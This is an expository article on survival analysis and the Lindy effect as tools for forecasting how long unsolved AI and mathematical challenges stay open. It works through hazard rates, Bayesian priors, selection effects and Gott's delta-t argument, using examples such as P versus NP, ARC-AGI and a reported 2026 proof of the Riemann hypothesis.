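# Survival analysis and the Lindy effect applied to unsolved AI challenges

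## What does it mean to ask how long an AI challenge will last?

Researchers in artificial intelligence have long measured their field by tasks that machines could not yet do. In a 1988 speech, the computer scientist Raj Reddy set out several of these "grand challenges", including a chess machine of world-champion strength and a telephone that translates. Engineers have since met some of Reddy's goals but not others, according to *What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?*, part of AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI. Newer challenges include benchmarks, which are scored sets of test questions, and open problems in mathematics. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as a patient's death or a machine's breakdown. If the event is the solution of a challenge, the same methods can be used to examine whether the time it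 has already been open helps predict how much longer it will stay open.

Estimates of how long a challenge will last can rest on opposite assumptions, even for the same problem. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly is also one that a computer can solve quickly. In *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, Lipton and Regan (2019) counted 63 years since 1956, when Kurt Gödel raised it in a letter to John von Neumann. Assuming that a reader comes across the problem at a random moment in its life, they calculated even odds of a solution between 2040 and 2208. On this reasoning, the longer a problem has been open, the longer it is likely to stay open. Lipton and Regan also recount a 2010 estimate by *New Scientist* magazine, which used the histories of 18 mathematical conjectures to put the chance of a solution by 2024 at roughly 50%. That reasoning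 treats such problems as having a limited lifespan, much of which had already passed for P versus NP. The lack of a solution by 2024 is only mild evidence against the magazine's estimate, since an event with even odds fails to happen half the time.

### When a challenge starts and when it ends

A *challenge* is a task that somebody publicly declared unsolved by machines on a known date, with a success criterion that others can check. It starts on the date it is declared and ends when a machine first meets the criterion. Its *age* is the time since it started, and its *remaining lifetime* is the time from now until it ends. Mathematical conjectures fit this definition loosely, because mathematicians posed most of them without machines in mind.

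The age of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out, depends heavily on which start date is chosen. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* gives three candidates: 1859, when Bernhard Riemann published the conjecture; 1900, when David Hilbert put it on a list of problems for the new century; and 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute put it on another list. So when a proof arrived in November 2026, the hypothesis was 167, 126 or 26 years old. Nobody set it as a task for machines on any of those dates. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who describes it as the result that people had named over the last three decades as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Counted that way, it would be about thirty years old as an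 AI challenge.

The end date is no more certain, because it depends on what counts as a solution. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked with the company's model Claude, announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, instead of an ordinary paper. Independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof checkers had accepted the proof. These announcements were only a day apart, but other criteria could move the end date by years. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to be satisfied only once they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks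 will probably take years. The Metaculus forecasting question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI system "operating independently" to settle one of the problems on the Clay Institute's list and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. By Alpöge's own account, a human guided Claude to the right setting before Claude pulled ahead, so the November proof may never meet that wording, even if a journal publishes it.

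For a benchmark, the usual difficulty is deciding what score counts as a solution. François Chollet published ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to test how efficiently a system learns new skills, in 2019. In 2024, ARC Prize's *Beat ARC-AGI* called it unbeaten after five years and noted that progress had been slowing. That December, OpenAI's o3-preview model scored 75% with little computing power and 87% with more, which ARC Prize counts as the first effective solution. If the pass mark had been 80%, only the run with more computing power would have met it, and if it had been 90%, the challenge would still have been open at the end of the year.

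A criterion also has to cover the case where the task turns out to be impossible. Gasarch (2021), in *Is MATH Ready for P=NP?*, points out that it's not entirely clear what the Greeks wanted when they posed the squaring of the circle and the trisection of the angle around 400 BC. If they wanted a construction, neither problem was ever solved, but if they would have accepted a proof that no construction exists, trisection was solved in 1837. Gasarch adds that people disagree about whether some of Hilbert's problems are solved. Reddy's grand challenges have the same weakness. AI100 lists an accident-avoiding car among those "fully or significantly solved", and several dates could count as the point when it was "significantly" solved.

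An observer of an unsolved challenge knows only that its lifetime exceeds its present age. Statisticians call such a case *censored*, and the term also covers a challenge that its creators withdraw before anyone solves it. Experiments with a time limit can produce censored cases too. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, a 2026 paper, follows AI agents for at most 20 steps and records any that have not stopped by then as censored at step 20. Censored cases are common. Lipton and Regan report that 84 of the 144 conjectures that Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette studied in 2012 were still open. Excluding these would remove many of the longest-lived problems and make lifetimes look shorter than they are.

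### The survival function and the hazard rate

The *survival function*, S(t), is the probability that a challenge is still unsolved at age t. It starts at 1 and never rises. The Metaculus question provides an example that uses calendar dates instead of ages. At one point, its 17 forecasters together gave a 26.5% chance that the event would happen before 2030, so S was 73.5% at the start of that year. Their S falls to 50% in December 2035, 25% in August 2045, and 7.3% by the start of 2070.

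The *hazard rate*, h(t), is the chance per unit of time that somebody solves the challenge at time t, given that it is still open. A forecaster may assign a high hazard rate to 2060 and still think it very unlikely that the solution will come that year, because somebody will probably have solved the challenge sooner.

The two quantities determine each other. During a short interval dt the challenge ends with probability h(t)·dt, so the chance that it is still open shrinks by the factor 1 − h(t)·dt. Multiplying many such factors together gives an exponential, the relation that Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, uses throughout:

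S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u) du

H(t) is the accumulated hazard, the area under the hazard curve up to age t. A challenge that faces a hazard of 10% a year for three years and then 2% a year for ten has an accumulated hazard of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so its chance of still being open at age 13 is exp(−0.5), or 61%. This chance depends only on the total, so the same 0.5 spread evenly over the 13 years would also give 61%, though the forecast from then on could be very different.

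The useful number for a forecast made today is the *median remaining lifetime*, the time until S has fallen to half its present value. Ord describes it as a walk along the survival curve from the present age to the point where the curve is half as high. Since exp(−0.69) is about one half, it is also the time over which the cumulative hazard rises by 0.69. On the Metaculus curve, S halves between December 2035 and August 2045, so if the event has not happened by December 2035 and nobody has learned anything else by then, the median remaining lifetime will be just under ten years. Taking logarithms of the same figures gives the forecasters' implied hazard, which averages about 6.5% a year from 2030 to late 2035, 7% over the following decade and 5% from then until 2070. These rates are close to constant, given that the group supplied only a handful of percentages.

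### Falling, constant and rising hazard

The survey *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) notes that the hazard can take many shapes, while the survival function S can only decline. The hazard's shape determines what a forecaster should infer from another year without a solution.

A constant hazard makes age useless. At 5% a year the next 0.69 of hazard takes 0.69/0.05 years to build up, or about 14 years, and this is as true of a challenge declared last week as of one that has been open for a century. Each further year of survival moves the median date of solution back by exactly one year. Hisano and Sornette ended up with a model of this kind for mathematical conjectures, at 1% a year, which puts the median remaining lifetime at 69 years whatever the age. (Ord's "half-life" of AI agents, proposed in Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies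 the same mathematics to something else, the chance that an agent fails in the course of a single task.)

If the hazard falls with age, the longer a challenge has stayed open, the more likely it is to stay open for another year. Suppose the hazard equals one divided by the age, so it is 10% a year when the challenge is ten years old and 5% when it is twenty. The median remaining lifetime then always equals the age. This is the narrow form of the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have longer remaining lifetimes. The range of 2040 to 2208 for P versus NP follows from the same curve. Each year the challenge survives makes the median date two years later, because one year has passed and the median remaining lifetime has grown by another.

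An old challenge can be called due for a solution only if its hazard rises with age. If the hazard starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a year, the median remaining lifetime is almost 12 years at the start, a little over 5 at age ten and about 3 at age twenty.

| Hazard rate | Median remaining lifetime at age 10 | At age 20 | At age 40 | Change in the median date if the challenge survives from age 10 to 11 |
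|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling: 1/age | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | 2 years later |
| Constant: 5% a year | 13.9 years | 13.9 years | 13.9 years | 1 year later |
| Rising: 1% × age | 5.4 years | 3.2 years | 1.7 years | 8 months later |

The last column shows that another year without a solution pushes the median date back, even when the hazard is rising. S is lower at 11 than at 10, so the curve reaches half of its value at 11 later than half of its value at 10. A forecaster who believes in a rising hazard can say that less time remains than a year ago, but would need evidence other than the challenge's survival to move the predicted date earlier.

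For young challenges, the choice of hazard shape may make little difference. Lipton and Regan work out where their own range for P versus NP diverges from Hisano and Sornette's constant 1% yearly hazard. For a conjecture open for 87 years, both give about a 75% chance of at least 29 more. For one open for 300 years, Lipton and Regan's reasoning gives a 75% chance of at least another century, while the constant hazard gives 37%.

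### Age and calendar date

The hazard as described so far depends only on a challenge's age, but it may instead depend on the calendar date. The hazard might fall with age because researchers try the promising ideas first and run out of them, or rise with age because partial results accumulate. A new AI model, by contrast, becomes available on the same date to everyone working on any open challenge. A change in the hazard that affects all open challenges on the same date, whatever their age, is a *calendar effect*.

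The history of a single challenge is not enough to tell whether its hazard depends on its age or on the calendar date, because both increase together. A rise in the hazard would fit either explanation. Telling them apart requires comparing challenges with different start dates. If the hazard depends on age, challenges of the same age should behave alike even if they began decades apart. If it depends on the date, a challenge from 1976 and one from 2016 face the same hazard in 2026 and, other things equal, have the same median remaining lifetime.

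*167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) reports that in November 2026, within days of the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP differs from VNP. That question, an algebraic analogue of P versus NP, dates from the late 1970s. OpenAI also settled how fast a computer can in principle multiply two large grids of numbers, a question open since the late 1960s. The three problems were roughly 50, 60 and 167 years old. If the hazard of being solved depended only on a problem's age, it would be a coincidence that all three were solved in the same week, but a jump in what AI systems could do in 2026 would easily explain it.

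Three problems that people noticed because they were solved are not a fair sample, though, and P versus NP stayed open that week. The dates are also less independent than they look. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses OpenAI's release of 372 papers at once in October, which gave one date to results that may have taken very different amounts of time. One solution can also help with the next. Alpöge's timeline of the steps towards the Riemann proof, which Mowshowitz summarises, begins with an OpenAI announcement of 6 October. Such a chain raises the hazard for closely related problems but may not affect others, so a calendar effect may not be equally strong for all problems.

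Forecasters already treat the date as informative. Mowshowitz reports that the Metaculus forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis moved from the 2040s in July 2026 to 2035 just before the announcement, though he adds that many participants do not keep their forecasts up to date. A few more months added to a 167-year history could not plausibly change a hazard based on that history so much. P versus NP then saw an even larger change. Within about a week, the price on a prediction market for its resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%, which corresponds to a rise in the average hazard from about 5% a year to more than 60%. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction but thinks the market should already have been above 5%.

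## When does long survival imply a long future?

Some things have a longer expected remaining lifetime the older they get, a pattern that Eliazar (2017) calls "anti-aging" in *Lindy's Law*. Most everyday things have less time left as they age. Unsolved challenges follow the anti-aging pattern if their hazard rate falls with age. The rate could fall because each challenge becomes harder to solve over time. It could also fall across a group of challenges of fixed difficulty, because people solve the easy ones first.

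### Origins of the idea

The Lindy effect is named after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians met to talk over recent shows. In a 1964 article in *The New Republic*, Albert Goldman described a belief that a television comedian has a fixed stock of material, so frequent appearances use it up and shorten the comedian's career. This is nearly the reverse of the modern idea. In 1982, the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot used the name for a rule that a person's collected works, however long they already are, will on average continue for an equal additional amount. Ord thinks it is unclear whether Goldman and Mandelbrot were describing the same principle.

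Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk, extended the rule in the 2012 book *Antifragile* to everything that has no natural upper limit on its lifespan. A book that has been in print for forty years can be expected to stay in print for another forty, and if it lasts ten more years, for another fifty after that. Taleb excluded perishable things such as people. Ord objects that the rule should depend on how the hazard changes with age, not on whether something is perishable. In many perishable species of insects, frogs and grasses, most individuals die young and the survivors face a lower hazard, so their expected remaining lifetime increases with age over much of their lives.

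Eliazar worked out the mathematics of the Lindy effect in 2017 and connected it to the Pareto distribution, which economists use to describe incomes. Ord then examined which mechanisms could produce such a distribution of lifetimes.

### One broad form and two narrow ones

A steadily falling hazard always produces the broad form of the Lindy effect, in which remaining lifetimes tend to increase with age. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) models how long facts in a database stay current using a Weibull distribution, whose shape parameter determines whether the effect is present. The hazard falls with age if the shape is below 1, stays constant if it is exactly 1, and rises if it is above 1. The shape alone isn't enough to calculate the remaining lifetime from the age.

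Long survival implies a long future under the two narrow forms of the Lindy effect. One sets the *median* remaining lifetime equal to the age, and the other, Mandelbrot's, sets the *mean* remaining lifetime equal to the age. Each leads to a particular survival curve.

The mean remaining lifetime at age t is the area under the survival curve beyond t, divided by S(t). If it equals the age, then

∫ₜ^∞ S(u) du = t·S(t)

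Differentiating both sides gives −S(t) = S(t) + t·S′(t), so S′(t)/S(t) = −2/t. The hazard is the negative of this ratio, 2/t, and the survival function is

S(t) = (t₀/t)²

where t₀ is the age from which the rule applies. This is a Pareto distribution with exponent 2. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) follows Eliazar through the same derivation to model how long signals from alien civilisations last. Its exponents are higher by one because they describe the probability density and not the survival function.

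If the median remaining lifetime equals the age, the chance of survival must halve whenever the age doubles, so S(2t) = S(t)/2. For a curve proportional to t^(−α), doubling the age multiplies S by 2^(−α), which equals one half only if α = 1. This gives

S(t) = t₀/t

with a hazard of 1/t. (Strictly, a curve that wobbles around this one in a pattern that repeats at every doubling would also pass the test, but the Pareto curve is the smooth solution.)

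The two rules can't both hold, because a hazard can't be 1/t and 2/t at once. For a challenge that is 20 years old, they give very different forecasts:

| | Exponent 1 (median equals age) | Exponent 2 (mean equals age) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard at age 20 | 5% a year | 10% a year |
| Chance of still being open at age 40 | 50% | 25% |
| Chance of still being open at age 60 | 33% | 11% |
| Median remaining lifetime | 20 years | 8.3 years |
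| Mean remaining lifetime | infinite | 20 years |

Lipton and Regan's forecast for P versus NP used an exponent of 1 and gave even odds of a solution between 2040 and 2208. With an exponent of 2, the same odds would apply to the period from about 2029 to 2082. Anyone who says an old problem will "probably last as long again" therefore has to specify whether they mean the median or the mean.

The median is a safer choice than the mean, which is infinite under exponent 1 because a few extremely long lifetimes dominate the average. Ord warns that any calculation with such a mean depends on durations far beyond anything in the data, while the median is much less sensitive to them. But even the median rule fails for very young challenges. One day after someone declares a challenge, the rule would give even odds of a solution by the next day. The formula therefore needs a replacement at young ages,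 which an explanation of where the effect comes from also provides.

### A constant but unknown hazard

Ord's main result is that a forecaster who doesn't know how high a challenge's hazard is should expect a longer remaining lifetime the longer the challenge survives, even if the hazard is constant. The forecaster's estimate of the hazard can therefore fall without any change in the challenge or the work on it.

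The idea goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined repeatedly drawing a ball from an urn of black and white balls in an unknown proportion and putting it back. He assumed that every proportion was equally likely before the first draw. Under his *rule of succession*, the chance that the next ball is black after n white balls in a row is 1/(n + 2). If each year of work on a challenge is a draw and a black ball is a solution, the chance of a solution in the next year is 1/12 after ten failed years and 1/42 after forty.

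Under the same rule, after n failures, the chance of at least m more is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is one half when m = n + 1. The median remaining wait is therefore almost exactly as long as the run so far, even though the contents of the urn never change.

It isn't obvious what should count as a trial for an unsolved challenge, and *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows that this choice affects the answer. In its example, a region has had no earthquake for ten years. The chance of another decade without one is 2/3 if the decade counts as one trial and 11/21, or 52%, if each year does, and it approaches one half as the trials get shorter. Sevilla and Erdil recommend this limit, which gives a chance of 1/(1 + t/T) that T years without a success will continue for at least t more. The median remaining wait is then exactly T, which is the narrow median form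 of the Lindy effect. Gott's delta-t argument leads to the same formula.

Ord does the calculation in continuous time, starting from the assumption that the hazard is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum K. Averaging the survival curves for all these hazards gives

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt)

When Kt is large, the exponential term is negligible and S(t) is close to 1/(Kt), a power law with exponent 1. Suppose K is 20% a year. The expected hazard is 10% at the start, 6.9% at age 10, 4.6% at age 20 and 2% at age 50, when it is practically one divided by the age. The median remaining lifetime is 8 years at the start, 13 at age 10 and 21 at age 20.

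The expected hazard falls because survival is evidence that the hazard is low. A challenge with a hazard of 20% a year has only a 2% chance of reaching age 20, while one with a hazard of 1% has an 82% chance. A forecaster who sees a challenge reach that age should shift the odds between these two hazards by a factor of about 45 in favour of the lower one. Ord compares this to watching a radioactive sample of an unknown isotope. The longer the observer goes without seeing a decay, the more reason they have to think that the atoms were stable all along, even though the atoms' stability hasn't changed. The expected hazard can fall even when the actual hazard rises with age, as long as the forecaster is unsure enough of the actual hazard's scale.

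### Adding prior knowledge

Forecasters usually know something about a challenge before it has survived a single year. A *gamma distribution* is a convenient way to express such knowledge about an unknown hazard λ. It has a shape a and a scale b, and its density is proportional to

λ^(a−1) · e^(−bλ)

Here b is a number of years. (Many textbooks use "scale" for 1/b instead.) A challenge with hazard λ survives for t years with probability e^(−λt), so learning that it has survived multiplies the density by this factor. The product is another gamma distribution with the same shape, in which b + t replaces b. Three formulas follow:

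- expected hazard at age t: a/(b + t)
- survival function: S(t) = (b/(b + t))^a
- median remaining lifetime at age t: (b + t)(2^(1/a) − 1)

To derive the last formula, let m be the median remaining lifetime. Then S(t + m) must be half of S(t), so ((b + t)/(b + t + m))^a = 1/2, and solving for m gives the formula. The median increases by the same amount with every year of survival. *The Median Residual Lifetime*, a paper in *Operations Research*, links this linear increase to a gamma mixture of constant hazards and applies it to the length of strikes.

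The prior works as if the forecaster had watched similar challenges for *b* years before this one began and had seen *a* of them solved. The ratio *a/b* is the expected hazard at the start. For a given ratio, larger values of *a* and *b* mean the forecaster is more confident about the hazard. In the table below, the expected hazard always starts at 5% a year, but the confidence differs.

| Prior | Median remaining lifetime at age 0 | At age 10 | At age 40 | Expected hazard at age 40 |
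|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5, b = 10 years | 30 years | 60 years | 150 years | 1.0% |
| a = 1, b = 20 years | 20 years | 30 years | 60 years | 1.7% |
| a = 5, b = 100 years | 14.9 years | 16.4 years | 20.8 years | 3.6% |
| Hazard known to be 5% | 13.9 years | 13.9 years | 13.9 years | 5.0% |

Age matters little when t is small compared with b. With b at 100 years, ten years without a solution lengthen the median by a tenth, from 14.9 to 16.4 years. With b at 10 years, the same ten years double the median. The narrow median form is the extreme case in which a = 1 and b = 0, so the forecaster relies on age alone. Sevilla and Erdil, whose rule is this extreme case, warn that the rule performs poorly when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short. One example is a famously hard problem that was made into an AI benchmark last month.

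Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* uses a version of this method with separate trials to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The forecaster chooses a probability of success in the first trial, a number of "virtual successes" (which corresponds to *a*), a starting date and a definition of a trial. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that the basic model treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1%, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(100 + n) after n failed years. After fifty failed years this is 0.67%, compared with 1.9% under Laplace's original rule.

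Such a prior also makes disputes about starting dates matter less. Moving the start back by ten years lowers the chance in this example from 1/150 to 1/160. Under Laplace's rule, the chance would fall from 1/52 to 1/62, a proportionally larger drop.

### People solve the easy challenges first

So far, the range of possible hazards has represented one forecaster's uncertainty. The same arithmetic applies to a group of challenges that actually differ in difficulty. Fenner, Levene and Loizou (2015), in *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions*, give the formulas for a group with two constant hazards. The group's survival function is the weighted average of the two survival functions, and its hazard is the average of the two hazards, weighted by how many members of each type remain.

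Suppose people declare 1,000 challenges on the same day. Half are easy, with a hazard of 0.2 a year, and half are hard, with a hazard of 0.01. An observer can't tell which is which.

| Age | Easy challenges still open | Hard challenges still open | Average hazard per year | Median remaining lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.105 | 11 years |
| 10 | 68 | 452 | 0.035 | 55 years |
| 20 | 9 | 409 | 0.014 | 67 years |
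| 40 | 0 | 335 | 0.010 | 69 years |

The average hazard falls by almost 90% in the first twenty years, even though no single challenge gets harder, because the challenges still open are increasingly those that were hard from the start.

How fast the average hazard falls depends on how much the remaining challenges differ. Lesniewski (2026), in *Mortgage Burnout and Selection Effects in Heterogeneous Cox Hazard Models*, proves that if every individual hazard is constant, the average hazard falls at a rate equal to the variance of the hazards among the survivors. In the example, the variance is 0.009 at the start, so the average hazard initially falls by 0.9 percentage points a year. By age 20, nearly all of the remaining challenges are hard, so the variance is less than a tenth of its initial value and the average hazard barely changes. Lesniewski studies groups of mortgages. When interest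 rates drop, the homeowners who are quickest to refinance pay off their loans first, so the group's repayment rate later declines even if refinancing remains as attractive.

The classic example comes from aircraft maintenance. In *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (2000, first published in 1963), Proschan examined air-conditioning failures in a fleet of jet aeroplanes. In the pooled data, the failure rate seemed to decrease with time since the last failure. When Proschan analysed each aeroplane separately, the times between failures fitted a constant rate. The decrease came from pooling aeroplanes with different rates.

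Fenner and colleagues found a similar pattern in 3,363 popular search terms, using Google's monthly top-ten lists from 2004 to 2013. A mixture of two constant hazards closely matched how long the terms stayed on the lists. About 26% of terms belonged to a lasting group that lost 1.5% of its members a month, and the rest to a group that lost 43%. With these figures, the average hazard falls from about 32% a month at the start to little more than 2% after a year. The lasting group made up 74% of shopping terms but only 20% of entertainment terms. If AI challenges behave in the same way, the strength of the Lindy effect will depend on which challenges a forecaster pools.

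Sorting of this kind always produces the broad form of the effect, but not necessarily a narrow one. In the two-group example, the ratio of median remaining lifetime to age falls from more than five at age 10 to less than two at age 40. A gamma distribution of hazards gives an average hazard that falls as a/(b + t), which approaches the narrow median form if a = 1. Other distributions give different curves. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) models the decline in death rates during childhood by giving each individual a random number of "clocks", each of which can end the life at a constant rate. Individuals with many clocks die early, and the average hazard falls exponentially, eventually much faster than under a gamma distribution.

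### Do the survivors get harder?

Taleb's *Antifragile* explains the Lindy effect differently: some things gain strength from the stresses they survive, and their robustness grows in proportion to their age. Applied literally to a challenge, this would mean that every failed attempt makes the task harder, and it's difficult to see how that could happen. The Riemann hypothesis was the same statement in 2026 as in 1859, despite the failed attempts in between. If a benchmark's creators replace its questions with harder ones, the result is a new challenge whose age starts from zero. Taleb also allows for sorting when he remarks, in a line Ord quotes, that the technologies that were prone to aging are already dead.

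The hazard of a single challenge can still fall if the work on it changes. Researchers may run out of promising ideas, or decide after enough failures to work on something else. A solution in any given year would then be less likely, even though the task would be no harder. This is the version of Taleb's account that could hold for a challenge, and it concerns the researchers more than the challenge.

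The difference matters to a forecaster who has other evidence about difficulty. Under pure sorting, age is useful only as evidence about an unknown hazard, so fifty years of failure would add nothing for a forecaster who already knew the hazard. If the hazard falls because researchers give up, those fifty years remain informative however much the forecaster knows about the task's difficulty.

Lifetimes alone often can't show which explanation is right. Lesniewski proves that a group with gamma-distributed constant hazards produces the same data as a group whose members all share one falling hazard. Demographers face this problem when they study why death rates rise more slowly at very old ages. *Decelerating Mortality Rates in Older Ages and its Prospects through Lee-Carter Approach* contrasts a "heterogeneity hypothesis", under which the frail die earlier and leave healthier survivors, with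 an "individual-risk hypothesis", under which the slowdown happens within each person.

Ord suggests two ways to tell the explanations apart. One can either inspect each object closely enough to find its own hazard or run repeated experiments on a single object. Proschan could do the second because the air conditioning in one aeroplane fails repeatedly. A challenge ends only once, so the nearest substitute is to group challenges by how hard experts thought each one was on the day it was declared. If the hazard falls in the pooled data but stays flat within each group, sorting is the likely explanation. If it also falls within the groups, the result is less clear, since the experts may have failed to separate the easy challenges from the hard ones.

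Taleb also proposed a mechanism in which a thing's robustness drifts randomly and the thing ends when its robustness hits a minimum. Ord reports that this gives a Pareto curve with exponent 1/2, so the median remaining lifetime is three times the age. For a challenge, the drifting quantity would be the distance between the best existing method and a solution. This seems a poor fit because researchers keep the methods that work, so the distance rarely grows. Unless researchers have clearly stopped working on an old challenge, sorting is the more plausible reason for it to have a low hazard.

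### Observed lifetimes and beliefs

Ord separates an *empirical* Lindy effect, which appears in observed lifetimes, from an *epistemic* one, which appears in a rational forecaster's estimates. Researchers can test for the empirical effect by collecting lifetimes and checking whether the hazard falls with age. They cannot refute the epistemic effect in the same way, because it follows from the forecaster's assumptions and observations so far, and a critic can only argue that the assumptions were poor.

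A forecaster's estimate of a challenge's remaining lifetime can increase with the challenge's age even when the hazard is constant. Suppose that all AI challenges have the same constant hazard of 5% a year, but a forecaster knows only that the rate is between 0 and 20%. For the first challenge the forecaster sees, the expected remaining lifetime should increase with age. After hundreds of challenges, the forecaster will know that the rate is close to 5%, and the age of the next one will hardly affect the estimate. Ord similarly argues that a forecaster who has seen the lifetimes of millions of people learns almost nothing about the human hazard rate from one more survivor.

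If challenges really differ in difficulty, more data will not remove the Lindy effect. The data will show how widely the hazards vary, but not where a particular open challenge falls in that range, so its age remains useful evidence. Similarly, a sample of an unknown isotope that has not decayed for a long time probably has a long half-life, even though physicists know the half-lives of the common isotopes precisely. Once someone identifies the isotope, the sample's age no longer helps predict when it will decay.

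An AI challenge's age is therefore useful to forecasters only if hazards vary widely across challenges and forecasters are bad at judging difficulty by other means. Age adds less to a forecast as those other judgments improve.

### Where the effect fades

The narrow forms imply that remaining lifetimes grow without limit. Constant hazards can produce this only if some of the possible hazards are arbitrarily close to zero. Ord shows that if every hazard is above some minimum, the survival curve eventually approaches an exponential and the Lindy effect disappears.

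If every challenge has a hazard of at least ε, each one survives another m years with a probability of at most e^(−εm), so the median remaining lifetime can never exceed 0.69/ε, whatever the age. In the group of 1,000 challenges, the minimum hazard is 0.01, which limits the median to 69 years. The median reaches 55 years by age 10 and can gain at most 14 more after that.

The hazard could have a minimum if AI companies routinely tried each new model on every well-known open problem, so that even a neglected one had some chance of being solved each year. Suppose this added 2 percentage points to a yearly hazard of one divided by the challenge's age. At age 10, the median remaining lifetime would drop from 10 years to about 7. At age 100, it would drop from 100 years to 24, and it would not exceed 35 years at any age. The minimum would matter most for the oldest challenges, for which the Lindy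 effect gives the most pessimistic forecasts.

Impossible tasks have the opposite effect, because their hazard is zero. Suppose 10% of a group of challenges are impossible, like squaring the circle, and the rest have a hazard of 5% a year. The impossible ones make up 23% of the open challenges at age 20 and 45% at age 40. From age 44 they are the majority, so the median remaining lifetime is infinite.

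## Can a forecast be made from age alone?

So far, the rule that the median remaining lifetime equals the age has rested on assumptions about hazard rates. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same rule with his *delta-t argument*, published in *Nature* in 1993, which uses only a thing's age and the assumption that it is being observed at no special moment. If the argument is sound, a forecaster can put a range on the remaining lifetime of any open challenge knowing only its age.

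### From the Berlin Wall to a general rule

Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) quotes the account Gott later gave to *The New Yorker*. He was travelling cheaply around Europe and saw the Wall because it happened to be there, so he treated his visit as a random moment in its history, with a 50% chance of falling in the middle half. At the start of the middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life would be over and three quarters would remain, so its future would be three times as long as its past. At the end, its future would be a third as long as its past. Gott therefore told a friend that there was a 50% chance that the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

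The general argument takes only a few steps. Let t be the age, T the total lifetime and r = t/T the fraction of the lifetime that is already over. If the moment is not special, r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The remaining lifetime, T − t, is more than Y times the age exactly when r is less than 1/(1 + Y), so

P(T − t > Y·t) = 1/(1 + Y)

When Y = 1, the probability is one half, so the median remaining lifetime equals the age. The chance that the remaining lifetime falls between a and b times the age is 1/(a + 1) − 1/(b + 1), a form that Crooked Timber's *Against the Copernicans* (2007) takes from the philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland. Setting a = 1/3 and b = 3 gives 3/4 − 1/4, or 50%. Setting a = 1/39 and b = 39, the range Gott usually quotes, gives 39/40 − 1/40, or 95%.

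### Plays and world leaders

On 27 May 1993, the day his paper came out, Gott listed the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows that were then open. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) reports that 40 had since closed, all within their 95% ranges. *Marisol*, which had run for 7 days, lasted another 10, and *Cats*, which had run for 3,885 days, lasted another 2,663. According to Ord, 42 had closed by 2016, all within their ranges. Gott also checked the 313 heads of state and government in power on the same day. The range was right for 295 and wrong for 17, a success rate of 94.55%, with one case undecided.

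However, an outcome is likely to fall within a range this wide, which for *Cats* ran from 100 days to 415 years. In *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument* (2003), the philosopher Elliott Sober compares such tests to checking whether a coin is fair by seeing if 100 tosses produce between 1 and 99 heads, which most biased coins would also do.

A stricter test uses how far through its run each show was in May 1993. If the date was a random moment, these positions should be spread evenly. Sober gives an anonymous referee's count of the 38 shows that had closed by the start of 2002, in which 20 were in the first half of their run and 18 in the second. When the referee divided the runs into twentieths, no twentieth contained more than four shows. The six shows still open in 2002 are censored, and any of them that was less than eight years old in 1993 must have been in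 its first half, so the full count would probably tilt a little further toward the first half. Even so, the shows pass this test too, and Sober allows that for Broadway shows a longer past may go with a longer future.

### The Riemann hypothesis as seen from 1993

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, was 134 years old when Gott's paper appeared. His rule would have given it a 95% chance of staying open for between 3.4 and 5,226 more years, or until some time between 1996 and 7219. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified a proof that November, after about 33 years, which is well inside the range.

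This success means very little, because the range ruled out only a solution within about three years and one more than five thousand years away. A proof in 2000 or in 6000 would have fit equally well. The 50% range was more informative, but it missed because it ran from 45 to 402 more years and so began in about 2038.

The rule gave a 20% chance of a proof within 33 years. Hisano and Sornette's constant hazard of 1% a year for mathematical conjectures would have given 28%, and a hazard of 5% a year would have given 81%. The proof is slight evidence for the higher hazards, but a single case is barely enough to distinguish a 20% forecast from a 28% one.

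### What changes once the forecaster knows the age

Caves, a physicist, objects that Gott's rule is true of a group of things whose ages nobody has looked at, while Gott applies it to single things whose ages he knows. In a large collection of things in progress, about half are in the first half of their lives, so one picked without looking at its age has an even chance of lasting as long again. But someone who knows its age should compare it only with things that have reached the same age, and there is no reason why half of those should last as long again.

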